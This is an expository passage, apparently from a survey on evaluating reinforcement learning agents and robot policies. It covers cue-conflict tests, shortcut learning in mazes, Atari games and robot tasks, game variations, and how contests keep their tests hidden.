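In the test with a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference but remained competent. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, although others still went to the gem. If the agents had learned only "yellow", changing the line from red to green should have made no difference.

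The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. Against a black background, the objects look like this in each grid:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
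| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the reward is the same. Suppose it learns to use the green channel. In a test with a red line and a yellow gem, the line doesn't appear in that channel, so the agent goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. In a test with a green line and a yellow gem, both appear in the green channel, and the line looks exactly as it did there in training, so the agent goes to the line and appears to prefer shape. An agent that learned to use the red channel would do the opposite in both tests.

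The original mazes had textured backgrounds with unequal amounts of red, green and blue, so objects were easier to spot in some color channels than in others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the results for the red and green lines differed so much. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results of the two tests were much more similar.

They also offered these agents a red line and a green line. Because the shapes are the same, the choice between them directly shows which colour channel an agent prefers. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they had learned to use both channels. They then regressed each agent's preference for the yellow gem over the red line on its preference for green over red. The $R^2$ was 0.56, so channel preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in what had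 looked like a preference for colour over shape.

One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which is visible in only one color channel. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in that channel, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. The agents split about evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why.

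### One trained agent is a sample of one

When the agents were retrained with the same procedure, their preferences changed. In the CoinRun experiments, by contrast, retraining changed the score on ordinary new levels by only about one percentage point. Results on conflict tests vary much more because the reward doesn't favour either choice, so small chance differences early in training can determine which one the agent learns.

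Suppose half the agents produced by a training method choose the line 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Testing one agent on 1,000 levels measures that agent's preference with a standard error of about 1.3 points. But the standard deviation between agents is 30 points, so the same result has a standard error of about 30 points as an estimate of the method's average. Testing ten agents reduces that error to about 9.5 points and testing a hundred reduces it to 3, while adding test levels has almost no effect.

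Rare behaviour is harder still to catch. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three colour channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement whenever both lines were pure red, green or blue. A search through this many results will turn up some oddities, so "one in 512" is a loose estimate. If it is right, a tester would need about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one like it.

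Changing the maze and the network can reverse the overall result. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects with a fixed colour and shape, some of them on one object and then another. They offered each agent all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, or neither. Then they gave every object a score $V$ for each agent, as chess federations rate players, so that

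$$P(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining clear-cut pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though the agents had never faced a choice between two goals in training.

In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. The objects were 16 pixels wide, so their shapes were much easier to see than in the original maze, where a visible line or gem was often only one to four pixels in total. The network was also different. But the result depended on the particular shape, so it makes little sense to ask whether agents in general prefer colour or shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds. In Brown and Young's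 fitted model, the strengths were 8.9 for "cross", 4.5 for "red" and 3.5 for "diamond".

Agents trained on one goal and then another also kept some preference for features of the first goal, so a tester needs to know an agent's whole training history. Brown and Young used only one training seed per agent. They argue that having many agents with similar training histories partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for the overall trends but less so for individual agents, such as the one trained on the red diamond.

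### Robots that follow the camera angle

Cue-conflict tests are now common in robotics for policies that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a model that already connects images with text, then train it on demonstrations without any reward, so the test results only partly apply to reinforcement learning.

Gerigk and colleagues trained policies on two simulated tasks, each with a different bowl to pick up and a different camera angle. In the test, they swapped the angles. They counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl when it first closed. For each policy, they used three training seeds and ran 40 episodes on each of the four combinations of task and angle.

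They then retrained the policies with a remedy they call task scrubbing. During training, a small extra network learns to predict the task from the policy's visual features, while the visual part of the policy learns to make that prediction harder. The visual signs of the task keep shifting, so the instruction becomes a more reliable indicator of the task. The table shows average percentages before and after scrubbing.

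| Policy | Success, swapped angles | Shortcut rate | Success, familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Before scrubbing, SmolVLA and π0 both did badly with swapped angles. π0 went for the wrong bowl almost every time, while SmolVLA never did but still failed to complete the task in 90% of episodes. Both policies had trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone didn't determine whether a policy learned the shortcut.

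A policy with a shortcut rate of zero can still fail to follow instructions. After scrubbing, π0 still failed in about half of the episodes with swapped angles, though no longer by going to the wrong bowl. Scrubbing also left the cue in the visual features, since a simple classifier could still identify the task from them after training.

Results also varied between training seeds. Scrubbing worked for two of the three π0.5 seeds, but the third still had a shortcut rate of about 90%, according to Gerigk and colleagues, although an average of 28% over three seeds allows at most about 85%. Before scrubbing, the standard deviation between SmolVLA-V1 seeds was 26 points.

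The results after scrubbing probably overstate somewhat how well it works. The strength of scrubbing has to suit each policy and task, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it using the shortcut rate and the success rate on swapped pairings, with a single seed. A developer who couldn't see the conflict test would need another way to choose the strength, and Gerigk and colleagues say that finding a reliable method is an open problem.

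A repeat of the experiment used a physical robot that placed a cup on the left or right. In training, a purple cup and a blue towel in the background always went with the instruction "left", and a green cup without the towel always went with "right". When these pairings were swapped, SmolVLA-V1 followed the cue in every episode before scrubbing and the instruction in every episode afterwards. With cup colour as the only cue, its shortcut rate was just 17.5% before scrubbing. Each of these figures comes from a single trained policy.

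Running a robot is slow, so Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate the shortcut rate from a policy's internal signals. They averaged the signals that feed into its actions for each familiar pairing, then checked which average a swapped case $x$ resembled more:

$$m(x) = \frac{\lVert h(x) - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h(x) - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

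Here $h(x)$ is the signals in the swapped case, $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average for the familiar pairing with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for the familiar pairing with the same camera angle. A positive value means the policy is internally closer to doing what the camera angle suggests. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera angle, the ranking by this measure closely matched the ranking by shortcut rate (Kendall's $\tau_b = 0.83$, where 1 is a perfect match). The measure needs only the first image of each demonstration, so a developer could check many training seeds with little computation.

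### When one conflict isn't enough

A policy can fail a conflict test because it relies on a different cue from the one the tester had in mind. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six robot policies on tasks that required the arm to pick up a named object. They first replaced the object with another and kept the instruction. Five policies almost always reached for the place where the original object had been in training. These policies might have recognised the scene and repeated the usual movement, or they might have linked the object's *name* to a place, since either habit would send the arm to the same spot.

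To separate them, Zhang and colleagues left the scene alone and asked for a different object in it.

| What the policy relies on | Object moved, same instruction | Same scene, different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Old place of the object | Place of the scene's usual task |
| A place linked to the name | Old place of the object | Place where the requested object stood in its own training scenes |
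| Seeing the named object | New place of the object | Where the requested object is now |

Three policies, including SmolVLA, relied on the scene. The other three (π0, π0-FAST and, usually, π0.5) moved to the place they associated with the name. Because these three respond to instructions, they would have passed a test that checked only whether changing the words changed the movement.

π0.5 sometimes reached the object in its new place, in 42 of 200 episodes. But in two of the five tasks, that new place was also where some other task's object had stood in training, so the arm could have gone there out of habit. Without those cases the count falls to 29. When a tester moves a goal, it should go somewhere that no known shortcut would lead.

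A policy that follows a cue may still have the skill being tested. Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route in π0.5 from the instruction to the arm movements, so the words could influence the arm only through image processing. The policy then reached the moved object in 64 episodes instead of 29. When they blocked the route through the image and left the direct one open, the policy never reached the object. π0.5 evidently had some ability to find the named object, but the learned link between the name and a place often overrode that ability. In the original scenes, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests did not reveal the conflict.

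Tests also need a careful definition of following the cue. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave robot policies new instructions in familiar scenes and recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether it touched the object from the scene's original task. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, touched the requested object in 4.7% of episodes and the original one in 83.6%. For another policy, π0, the two rates add up to 108% in one set of tasks, because an arm can touch both objects in the same episode. Recording only where the gripper first closes, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids this double counting.

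### Can a choice be wrong if training never settled the goal?

Arguably, the agents in the maze did nothing wrong, because every goal in training was both yellow and a line, and no reward indicated which mattered. Langosco and colleagues accept this, and call choosing the gem goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted lines. They compare the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goal from their behaviour but can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation it observes. Similarly, an agent that has only seen yellow lines has no way to determine which feature its designer wanted it to pursue.

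A conflict test checks what people can conclude from an agent's score, even if the agent isn't at fault for following the cue. An agent that scores perfectly on yellow lines may have learned to find lines, yellow things, or whatever is bright in the green channel, and the score is equally compatible with all three. If a benchmark's builder has presented that score as evidence that agents recognise shapes, a conflict test can show that it isn't.

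Robot benchmark scores can be poor measures of whether a policy follows instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy that succeeded in 47.8% of episodes on 24 household tasks when it trained and ran with instructions, and in 44.6% when it never received any. The 47.8% is therefore very weak evidence that the policy follows instructions. When Fang and colleagues removed the instructions from OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, its average success rate fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%. On the part of LIBERO in which every task shares the same scene, it fell from 97.9% to 10%. Benchmark designers can get a more informative score by setting several tasks in each scene.

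A tester can report a shortcut rate only if somebody has decided which feature is the goal. The test's builder should decide this before seeing any results, because otherwise they could call either choice a failure afterwards. The decision is easy for robots that are given instructions, since the goal is to follow the instruction. In the yellow-line maze it is arbitrary, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek sensibly report preferences instead of errors.

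If a benchmark includes conflict tests in its total score but supplies only training levels in which the cue and the goal always agree, each agent's rank will depend partly on its random training seed. The benchmark's designers can address this by adding some training levels that separate the cue from the goal, or by reporting the conflict results separately from the total.

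## Tests that change one feature or make the task easier

A cue-conflict test needs two targets that the agent could choose between, and many suspected cues don't offer such a choice. In those cases, the tester can change only the suspected feature and see whether the score falls. A lower score may mean that the agent relied on the feature, that the changed image confused it, or that the task became harder even for a player with exactly the intended skill.

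If a change makes the task easier, difficulty can't explain a fall in the agent's score. Designers can be wrong about which version is easier, so people should play both. Changing only one feature also narrows the search for the cause. It is harder to rule out that the agent failed because the images were unfamiliar, but this is less likely if the tester changes how an object behaves without changing how it looks.

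### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game *Pong*, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down to return a ball. A simple program controls the left-hand paddle, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The first side to 21 points wins, so the final point difference ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the left-hand paddle and the ball over 100,000 frames of random play (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*). An agent that lines up with the opposing paddle is therefore almost always lined up with the ball.

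*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reported an earlier hint of this in a home-made version of *Pong*. Agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball were often winning after about 6,000 rounds of training, but they did no better than random against a person or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time. The paper suggests that the agents had used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was. However, a new opponent also plays different shots, so this test changed more than one thing.

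Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut in agents they had built with human-readable decision rules. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. In *Pong*, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the Atari screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

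To test whether ordinary agents that learn from pixels do the same, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. This is strong evidence that they needed to see the opponent, but they had also never seen a court with only one paddle, and the unfamiliar image may have contributed to the drop.

A second edit addresses that objection by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. Each frame still looks like *Pong*, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is heading. The game shouldn't be any harder, because the opponent has less time to get into position.

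Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on six kinds of pixel-based agent and on people. They measure the change relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{\lvert M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}} \rvert},$$

where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ the score of random play, each on the old or the new version. A change of −100% means that the player has lost its whole lead over random play. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published scores, with random play at −20.6 in both versions.

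| Player | Ordinary *Pong* | Opponent freezes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The first four are all variants of DQN. IMPALA, which trains on experience gathered by many copies of the agent at once, showed almost no drop in performance. It was also weaker to begin with, but that can't fully explain the difference, because C51 was weaker still and its performance collapsed.

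The people were very bad at *Pong*. Their 55% improvement was just three points, and PPO's 85% loss still left it at roughly the people's starting score. The comparison shows only that the frozen opponent didn't make the game harder for people.

In a further experiment, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with some other inputs they considered irrelevant, and trained new agents. These averaged 17.5 in ordinary *Pong*, against 17.2 for agents that received everything, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. The task evidently doesn't require the agent to see the opponent, so the other agents failed because of what they had learned to rely on. If a benchmark builder has the resources to train a second agent without the suspected cue, that agent is a very useful control, especially when no human players are available.

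### Why attention maps had suggested otherwise

Researchers often check an agent with an importance map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. In maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for pixel-based *Pong* agents, the ball and both paddles were highlighted. A viewer would naturally conclude that the agents were following the ball and watching the opponent.

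A saliency map shows where a network gets its information, but not how it uses it. One agent could infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and use the ball only to judge when it will arrive. Another could track the ball and look at the opponent to decide where to aim. Both agents' maps would highlight the ball and both paddles, but only the first agent's performance would collapse if the opponent stopped moving.

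Maps of similar agents can also look completely different. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a *Pong* agent that beat its computer opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map showed attention to very little besides the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". The paper attributed this to the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent, and concluded that the agent had overfitted to that opponent. This warning was reasonable and came seven years before the invisible-opponent test, but the map did not show that the agent might be using the opposing paddle as a proxy for the ball.

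Saliency maps are still an easy way to find features an agent might be relying on. In the *Sonic* experiments, a map highlighted the scoreboard, and the researchers could then black it out and measure the effect. In *Pong*, the decision tree similarly suggested which object to freeze. In both cases, the conclusive evidence came from changing the game.

### Easier versions of Atari games

Blüml and colleagues extended the *Pong* test to the rest of the Atari collection with a tool called HackAtari. The games' source code is proprietary, so the tool changes the console's memory while a game is running. To freeze the opponent in *Pong*, the researchers found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the tool overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. HackAtari has more than 224 variations of over 33 games,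 including changes of colour, missing enemies and stationary obstacles.

The main comparison covers 17 games and 32 variations. All the agents except some of the object-based ones had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, and none had trained on the variations. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version. All did significantly worse on the variations overall, though IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players.

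For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited people online and gave each of them one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives 128 participants in some places and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, eight or nine per game.

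People's average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were *Bank Heist*, where the edit adds police cars that chase the player, and *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half of its lead over random play in 10 of the 15 games, and the others generally did worse. The table shows average scores before and after the change in some of the games.

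| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Seaquest*: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| *Breakout*: red paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Boxing*: red player | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
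| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Difficulty is a poor explanation for why an agent scores 13,525 in a game with monkeys and zero when the monkeys are removed.

The scoring can mislead in individual games, however. In *Bowling*, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 when the pins were simplified, but random play reached 90 on the same version, so going by the published scores, the game must be one of IMPALA's ten losses. In *Asterix*, a change of character raised the score of random play from 219 to 2,063. Collecting objects presumably earns more points in that version, which would exaggerate any player's improvement, and subtracting the random score doesn't correct for it. Counting objects collected instead of points could avoid the problem.

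### Are the failures shortcuts?

Blüml and colleagues argue that if a change doesn't make a game harder for people, an agent that fails must have learned to choose actions for the wrong reasons. They conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The *Pong* result supports this well, because there is separate evidence of what the agents were using. In several other games, a different explanation fits the same pattern of scores at least as well.

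*Kangaroo* is the clearest example. The player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and their agents learned to do that. If the agents in the later study did the same, removing the monkeys took away their source of points, and their training had given them no reason to climb. The game's reward would then be at fault. Agents in *Seaquest* may similarly have learned to score by shooting enemies, which would leave them with nothing to do when only divers remain to be rescued.

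The failures after a change of colour look more like problems of perception. The PPO agents received the games in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels, so turning the ball red changed its brightness in their input. The change is trivial for a person who sees a red ball on a colour screen, but it may be severe for the agents, and human scores can't be used to measure how severe.

A simpler version of a game can still be unfamiliar to an agent. In ordinary *Freeway*, the agent guides a chicken across a road, and a car that blocks the way soon moves on. If the cars are stationary, an agent that has learned to wait could stand behind one until time runs out. This may have happened to PPO, though the scores alone don't show it. The original game requires waiting for cars to pass, so learning to do so is hardly a shortcut.

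People also had several advantages unrelated to how they learned the game. They have a lifetime of experience with objects and know that a ball is still a ball when it changes colour. They read a description of each game's aim, whereas the agents had only the reward. The example page for *Freeway* mentions that all cars are stopped in the modified version, although the consent form described the changes as unknown. People always played the original first, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could also learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed.

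The human averages are also imprecise because so few people played each game. The 95% confidence intervals for the original and the variation are separate in only six of the 13 games in which people improved. Comparing each player's two scores would be more sensitive. But the argument requires only that people didn't get much worse, and the human results show nothing like the agents' large drop in performance.

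The study shows that these agents' skills are far narrower than their original scores suggest. To show that a particular failure comes from a shortcut, the tester must also identify the cue, as Delfosse and colleagues did in *Pong*. A practical first step would be to train a new agent on the easier version. If it also fails, the network probably can't see or play that version. If it succeeds, the original agent's failure comes from its training.

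Blüml and colleagues also acknowledge that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, so a 60% loss in one game isn't comparable to a 60% loss in another. They warn that once many researchers use these variations, agents may become fitted to them, and the scores would then lose their diagnostic value.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

One proposed remedy is to give the agent a description of the objects on the screen, with or without their exact appearance. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO, and found that colour changes mostly had little effect on them. In *Boxing* with a red player, an agent that saw only object outlines as black-and-white masks kept its score of 96, while pixel-based PPO fell from 99 to −1.

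This is expected, since an agent that never receives colours can't depend on them. We can't infer much from it about whether the agent avoids other shortcuts. Most object-based agents still scored much lower when the gameplay changed. The agent with black-and-white masks scored 732 in ordinary *Seaquest* and zero without enemies, where the pixel-based agent also scored zero.

The readable agents that Delfosse and colleagues designed were the most robust, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Some of that robustness reflects low initial scores. In *Breakout*, two agents that received lists of objects kept their scores of 38 and 21 when the ball turned red, but pixel-based PPO had scored 391 before the change. A small drop, like a small generalisation gap in Procgen, is impressive only when the score is also good.

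Giving an agent a list of the objects in a game doesn't prevent shortcuts. The agent whose decision tree revealed the *Pong* shortcut used such a list, and it relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. A person fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list.

It isn't clear why IMPALA held up better than the other pixel-based agents. Blüml and colleagues mention its way of collecting experience and its smoother updates, and suggest that a network's design matters more than the training algorithm. But PPO has the simple network from early Atari work in the paper's main text and an IMPALA-style network in its appendix. If the appendix is right, the network can't explain the difference between IMPALA and PPO.

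### One visual feature at a time

Atari edits often change several things at once. Removing the enemies from a game, for example, alters the picture, the dangers and the available points. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple platform game in which the tester can change one visual setting without changing anything else. The agent runs to the right and jumps over obstacles. It earns reward for covering new ground and loses some for jumping, standing still and taking time.

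The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings. The two settings in each pair differ in a single visual parameter and have identical physics and rewards. The pairs belong to six groups: filters over the whole image, lighting effects, the colour of the layout, the background, distracting objects, and the agent's appearance.

A short piece of mathematics shows what this design guarantees. Let $s$ be the true state of the game, $\xi$ the visual settings, and $O_\xi(\cdot \mid s)$ the process that draws the picture $o$. A policy $\pi$ chooses actions from the picture alone. Averaging over the pictures that a state can produce gives the policy's behaviour in that state:

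$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim O_\xi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\pi(a \mid o)\right].$$

Playing the game with look $\xi$ is then equivalent to following $\pi_\xi$ in the underlying game, which has no look. If the score drops when only the look changes, the agent must be acting differently in the same situations.

Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents on each pair with ten seeds, for 25 million steps per seed. An episode counted as a success if the agent covered 490 units of a course of about 500. The table shows the average success rate and the relative losses in success rate and distance.

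| What changed | Pairs | Success, training look | Success, new look | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Layout colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

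Results differ widely within a group, which the averages don't show. Agents trained on a black background lost 92.2% of their success on a purple one and 98.9% on random noise, while those trained on three photographs lost none on a fourth. Adding computer-controlled characters as distractors had little effect, but when seven shapes identical to the agent were added, it lost 92.0% of its success. The figure for layout colour comes from a single change, from cyan to red.

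The ranking of the groups also depends on how the researchers picked the pairs. They ran the same kind of PPO agent on many settings, then chose pairs whose losses ranged from mild to severe. They call the result a reference set and warn against reading it as a universal order of difficulty.

In many pairs, the agents kept moving forwards but no longer finished. Darkening the edges of the picture reduced the distance covered by only 2.2% but the success rate by 80.0%, so anyone who measured only distance would have concluded that the agents coped well. Part of the difference comes from the strict definition of success, because an agent that gets stuck at the last obstacle covers most of the course and still fails. Cherepanov and colleagues recommend reporting distance, success and reward together, since a small gap in reward can also mean that the agent failed under both looks.

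The success rate needs a baseline too. A program that always presses right and jump, without looking at the screen, finishes 59% of the time, so the agents' 60% after a change in their own appearance is not very reassuring. With the filters, the agents finish only 11% of the time, far less than the blind program, so the altered picture must have led them into worse actions than ignoring it would have. Reward distinguishes skilled play from constant jumping better than success rate does, because each jump reduces it. The blind program earns about −5,000, while trained agents earn −100 to −400 with the visuals they were trained on.

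If anything, the success rates under the new looks overstate how well the agents would transfer in practice. To measure how well an agent could transfer at its best, the researchers took each run's best result from any point in training, separately for the two looks. A developer who couldn't see the new look wouldn't know when to stop training and would probably end up with a worse agent.

These losses may not all reveal shortcuts. The physics stayed the same, but changing the appearance can also hide information. Heavy random noise may make obstacles hard for anyone to see, so the 85.6% loss it caused is difficult to interpret. Shifting every hue to its opposite leaves the outlines in place, so the 98.8% loss it caused is much better evidence of a weakness in what the agent had learned.

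An agent can fail when the background changes even if the background was never a cue for what to do. A background that is black in every training frame, for example, carries no information about when to jump. The agent may have learned to treat anything that isn't black as something to stand on or avoid, which works until the background turns purple. Or it may have learned a sensible rule that its network can only apply to pictures with a dark background. The score would be the same in both cases. Testing the agent on a background only slightly lighter than black would help distinguish them, since the first rule might break at once while the second should fail gradually.

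Cherepanov and colleagues also tried to make agents more robust by altering the training images. Covering parts of the image with random colours improved success in seven of the eight hardest pairs, though large losses remained. Randomly cropping and resizing the image stopped the agent from learning the game at all. The researchers attribute this to the loss of screen positions, which an agent needs to judge how far away a cliff is and when to jump.

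## Keeping tests hidden and limiting feedback

The researchers who modified the Atari games warned that their variations would lose diagnostic value once people started fitting agents to them. This can happen to any published test. Developers who can see the held-out levels can train on them, or watch an agent fail and adjust its rewards, network or training arenas until it passes. Hiding the tests prevents both. But developers can still submit many agents and keep the one that scores best, so the benchmark's builder also has to decide how much to tell them about their results.

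*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early benchmark of 58 levels from three *Sonic* games and publicly listed the 11 levels it held out for testing. An algorithm could learn on each held-out level for a million time steps, and its score was the average reward per episode over that time, out of a maximum of about 10,000. PPO scored 1,489 when it started from scratch and 3,128 when it had first trained on the other 47 levels, while people averaged 7,438. A script that ignored the screen and repeated the button presses that had earned the most reward scored 1,904. Because the held-out levels are public, anyone can test new ideas on them as often as they like, so the scores can become less informative over time even if nobody cheats.

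### What four contests kept hidden

Contest organisers can keep tests hidden because they run the final evaluation themselves. In four reinforcement learning contests, organisers hid different things depending on what they wanted to block.

| Contest | What stayed hidden | What it was meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Retro Contest, 2018 | The levels used for the final ranking | Overfitting to the leaderboard's levels |
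| MineRL, 2019 | The textures and altered actions of the final round | Hand-written rules and ready-trained networks |
| MineRL, 2020 | Also the meaning of the actions and the inventory | Hand-made sets of actions and features |
| Procgen, 2020 | Four whole games | Tuning to games that teams already knew |

In OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), 229 teams submitted programs that learned to play new *Sonic* levels. Teams made about 20 submissions each on average, and after each submission they saw a video of their agent playing and its score on five levels OpenAI had built with a level editor. The organisers realised that teams could easily overfit to those five levels, so they reserved 11 others, made by skilled level designers, for the final ranking. The organisers ran the latest submission from each of the top ten teams three times on each of these levels.

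The ranking changed only a little. The team that had led the leaderboard also won the final with 4,692 points, against 4,070 for OpenAI's version of PPO. OpenAI took the results as a sign that "one can't cheat through this problem", since the best entries were tuned versions of general algorithms. The stable ranking is fairly good evidence that the leading teams hadn't just fitted their programs to five levels. It is weaker evidence that the programs avoided shortcuts, because a program could do well on both sets of levels by relying on something that all *Sonic* levels have in common.

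### Hiding whole games

Hidden levels test whether an agent can handle new levels of a game its developers know, but not whether the developers have fitted their *learning algorithm* to that game. Whiteson and colleagues warned about this problem, known as environment overfitting, and organisers can test for it by hiding entire games.

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that added four secret games to the 16 public ones in Procgen. Teams could not train agents for the secret games in advance, so they submitted their training code and the organisers ran it. The code trained a new agent for each game, using at most 8 million time steps and two hours on a single graphics processor. In the track that measured generalisation, the code could train each agent on only 200 levels of its game,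 and the organisers then tested the agent on 1,000 random levels. Teams were not allowed to include trained networks, and the system deleted large files to enforce this.

The winning team scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest possible results. The organisers' PPO baseline scored 0.20. The second-place team reached 0.53 with the same basic algorithm, mainly by tuning its settings and penalising large weights. Almost all the teams relied on tuning, and hidden games are meant to test whether the gains from tuning carry over to games the teams haven't seen.

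The four hidden games made up only a fifth of the score used for the final ranking, because all 20 games counted equally in the final evaluation. In the second round, they had made up half of a team's score, and six public games had made up the other half. A team that had tuned its program to the public games would still have benefited on 80% of the final score. The overall scores combine both kinds of game, so they don't show how much of the tuning carried over to games the teams had never seen.

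### Changing the look and disguising the controls

The single task in the MineRL contests was to obtain a diamond in the building game Minecraft. An agent had to collect wood, make tools from it, use them to mine stone, and so on up to an iron pickaxe. It earned points the first time it reached each of 12 milestones, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond, so an agent that got as far as stone earned 35 points in total. Teams also received many recordings of people playing.

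Developers may be tempted to program what they know about Minecraft into their agents. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers tried to prevent this. In the first round, teams submitted trained agents, and a committee checked the code for hand-written rules, which took more hours than expected. In the second round, the organisers retrained every submission from random weights in a version of Minecraft with altered actions and textures that no team had seen. They also deleted all files over 4 megabytes to stop teams from including a trained network.

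Six teams were in the top nine in both rounds. Three of them improved in the second round, including that round's winner, which went from 29.6 to 61.6 points, and the other three did worse. The first round's three highest scorers don't appear in the second round's top nine. Their agents could have depended on rules that no longer worked, but the teams may also have broken the contest rules or not taken part. The teams that improved also had more time to develop their methods, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the new textures.

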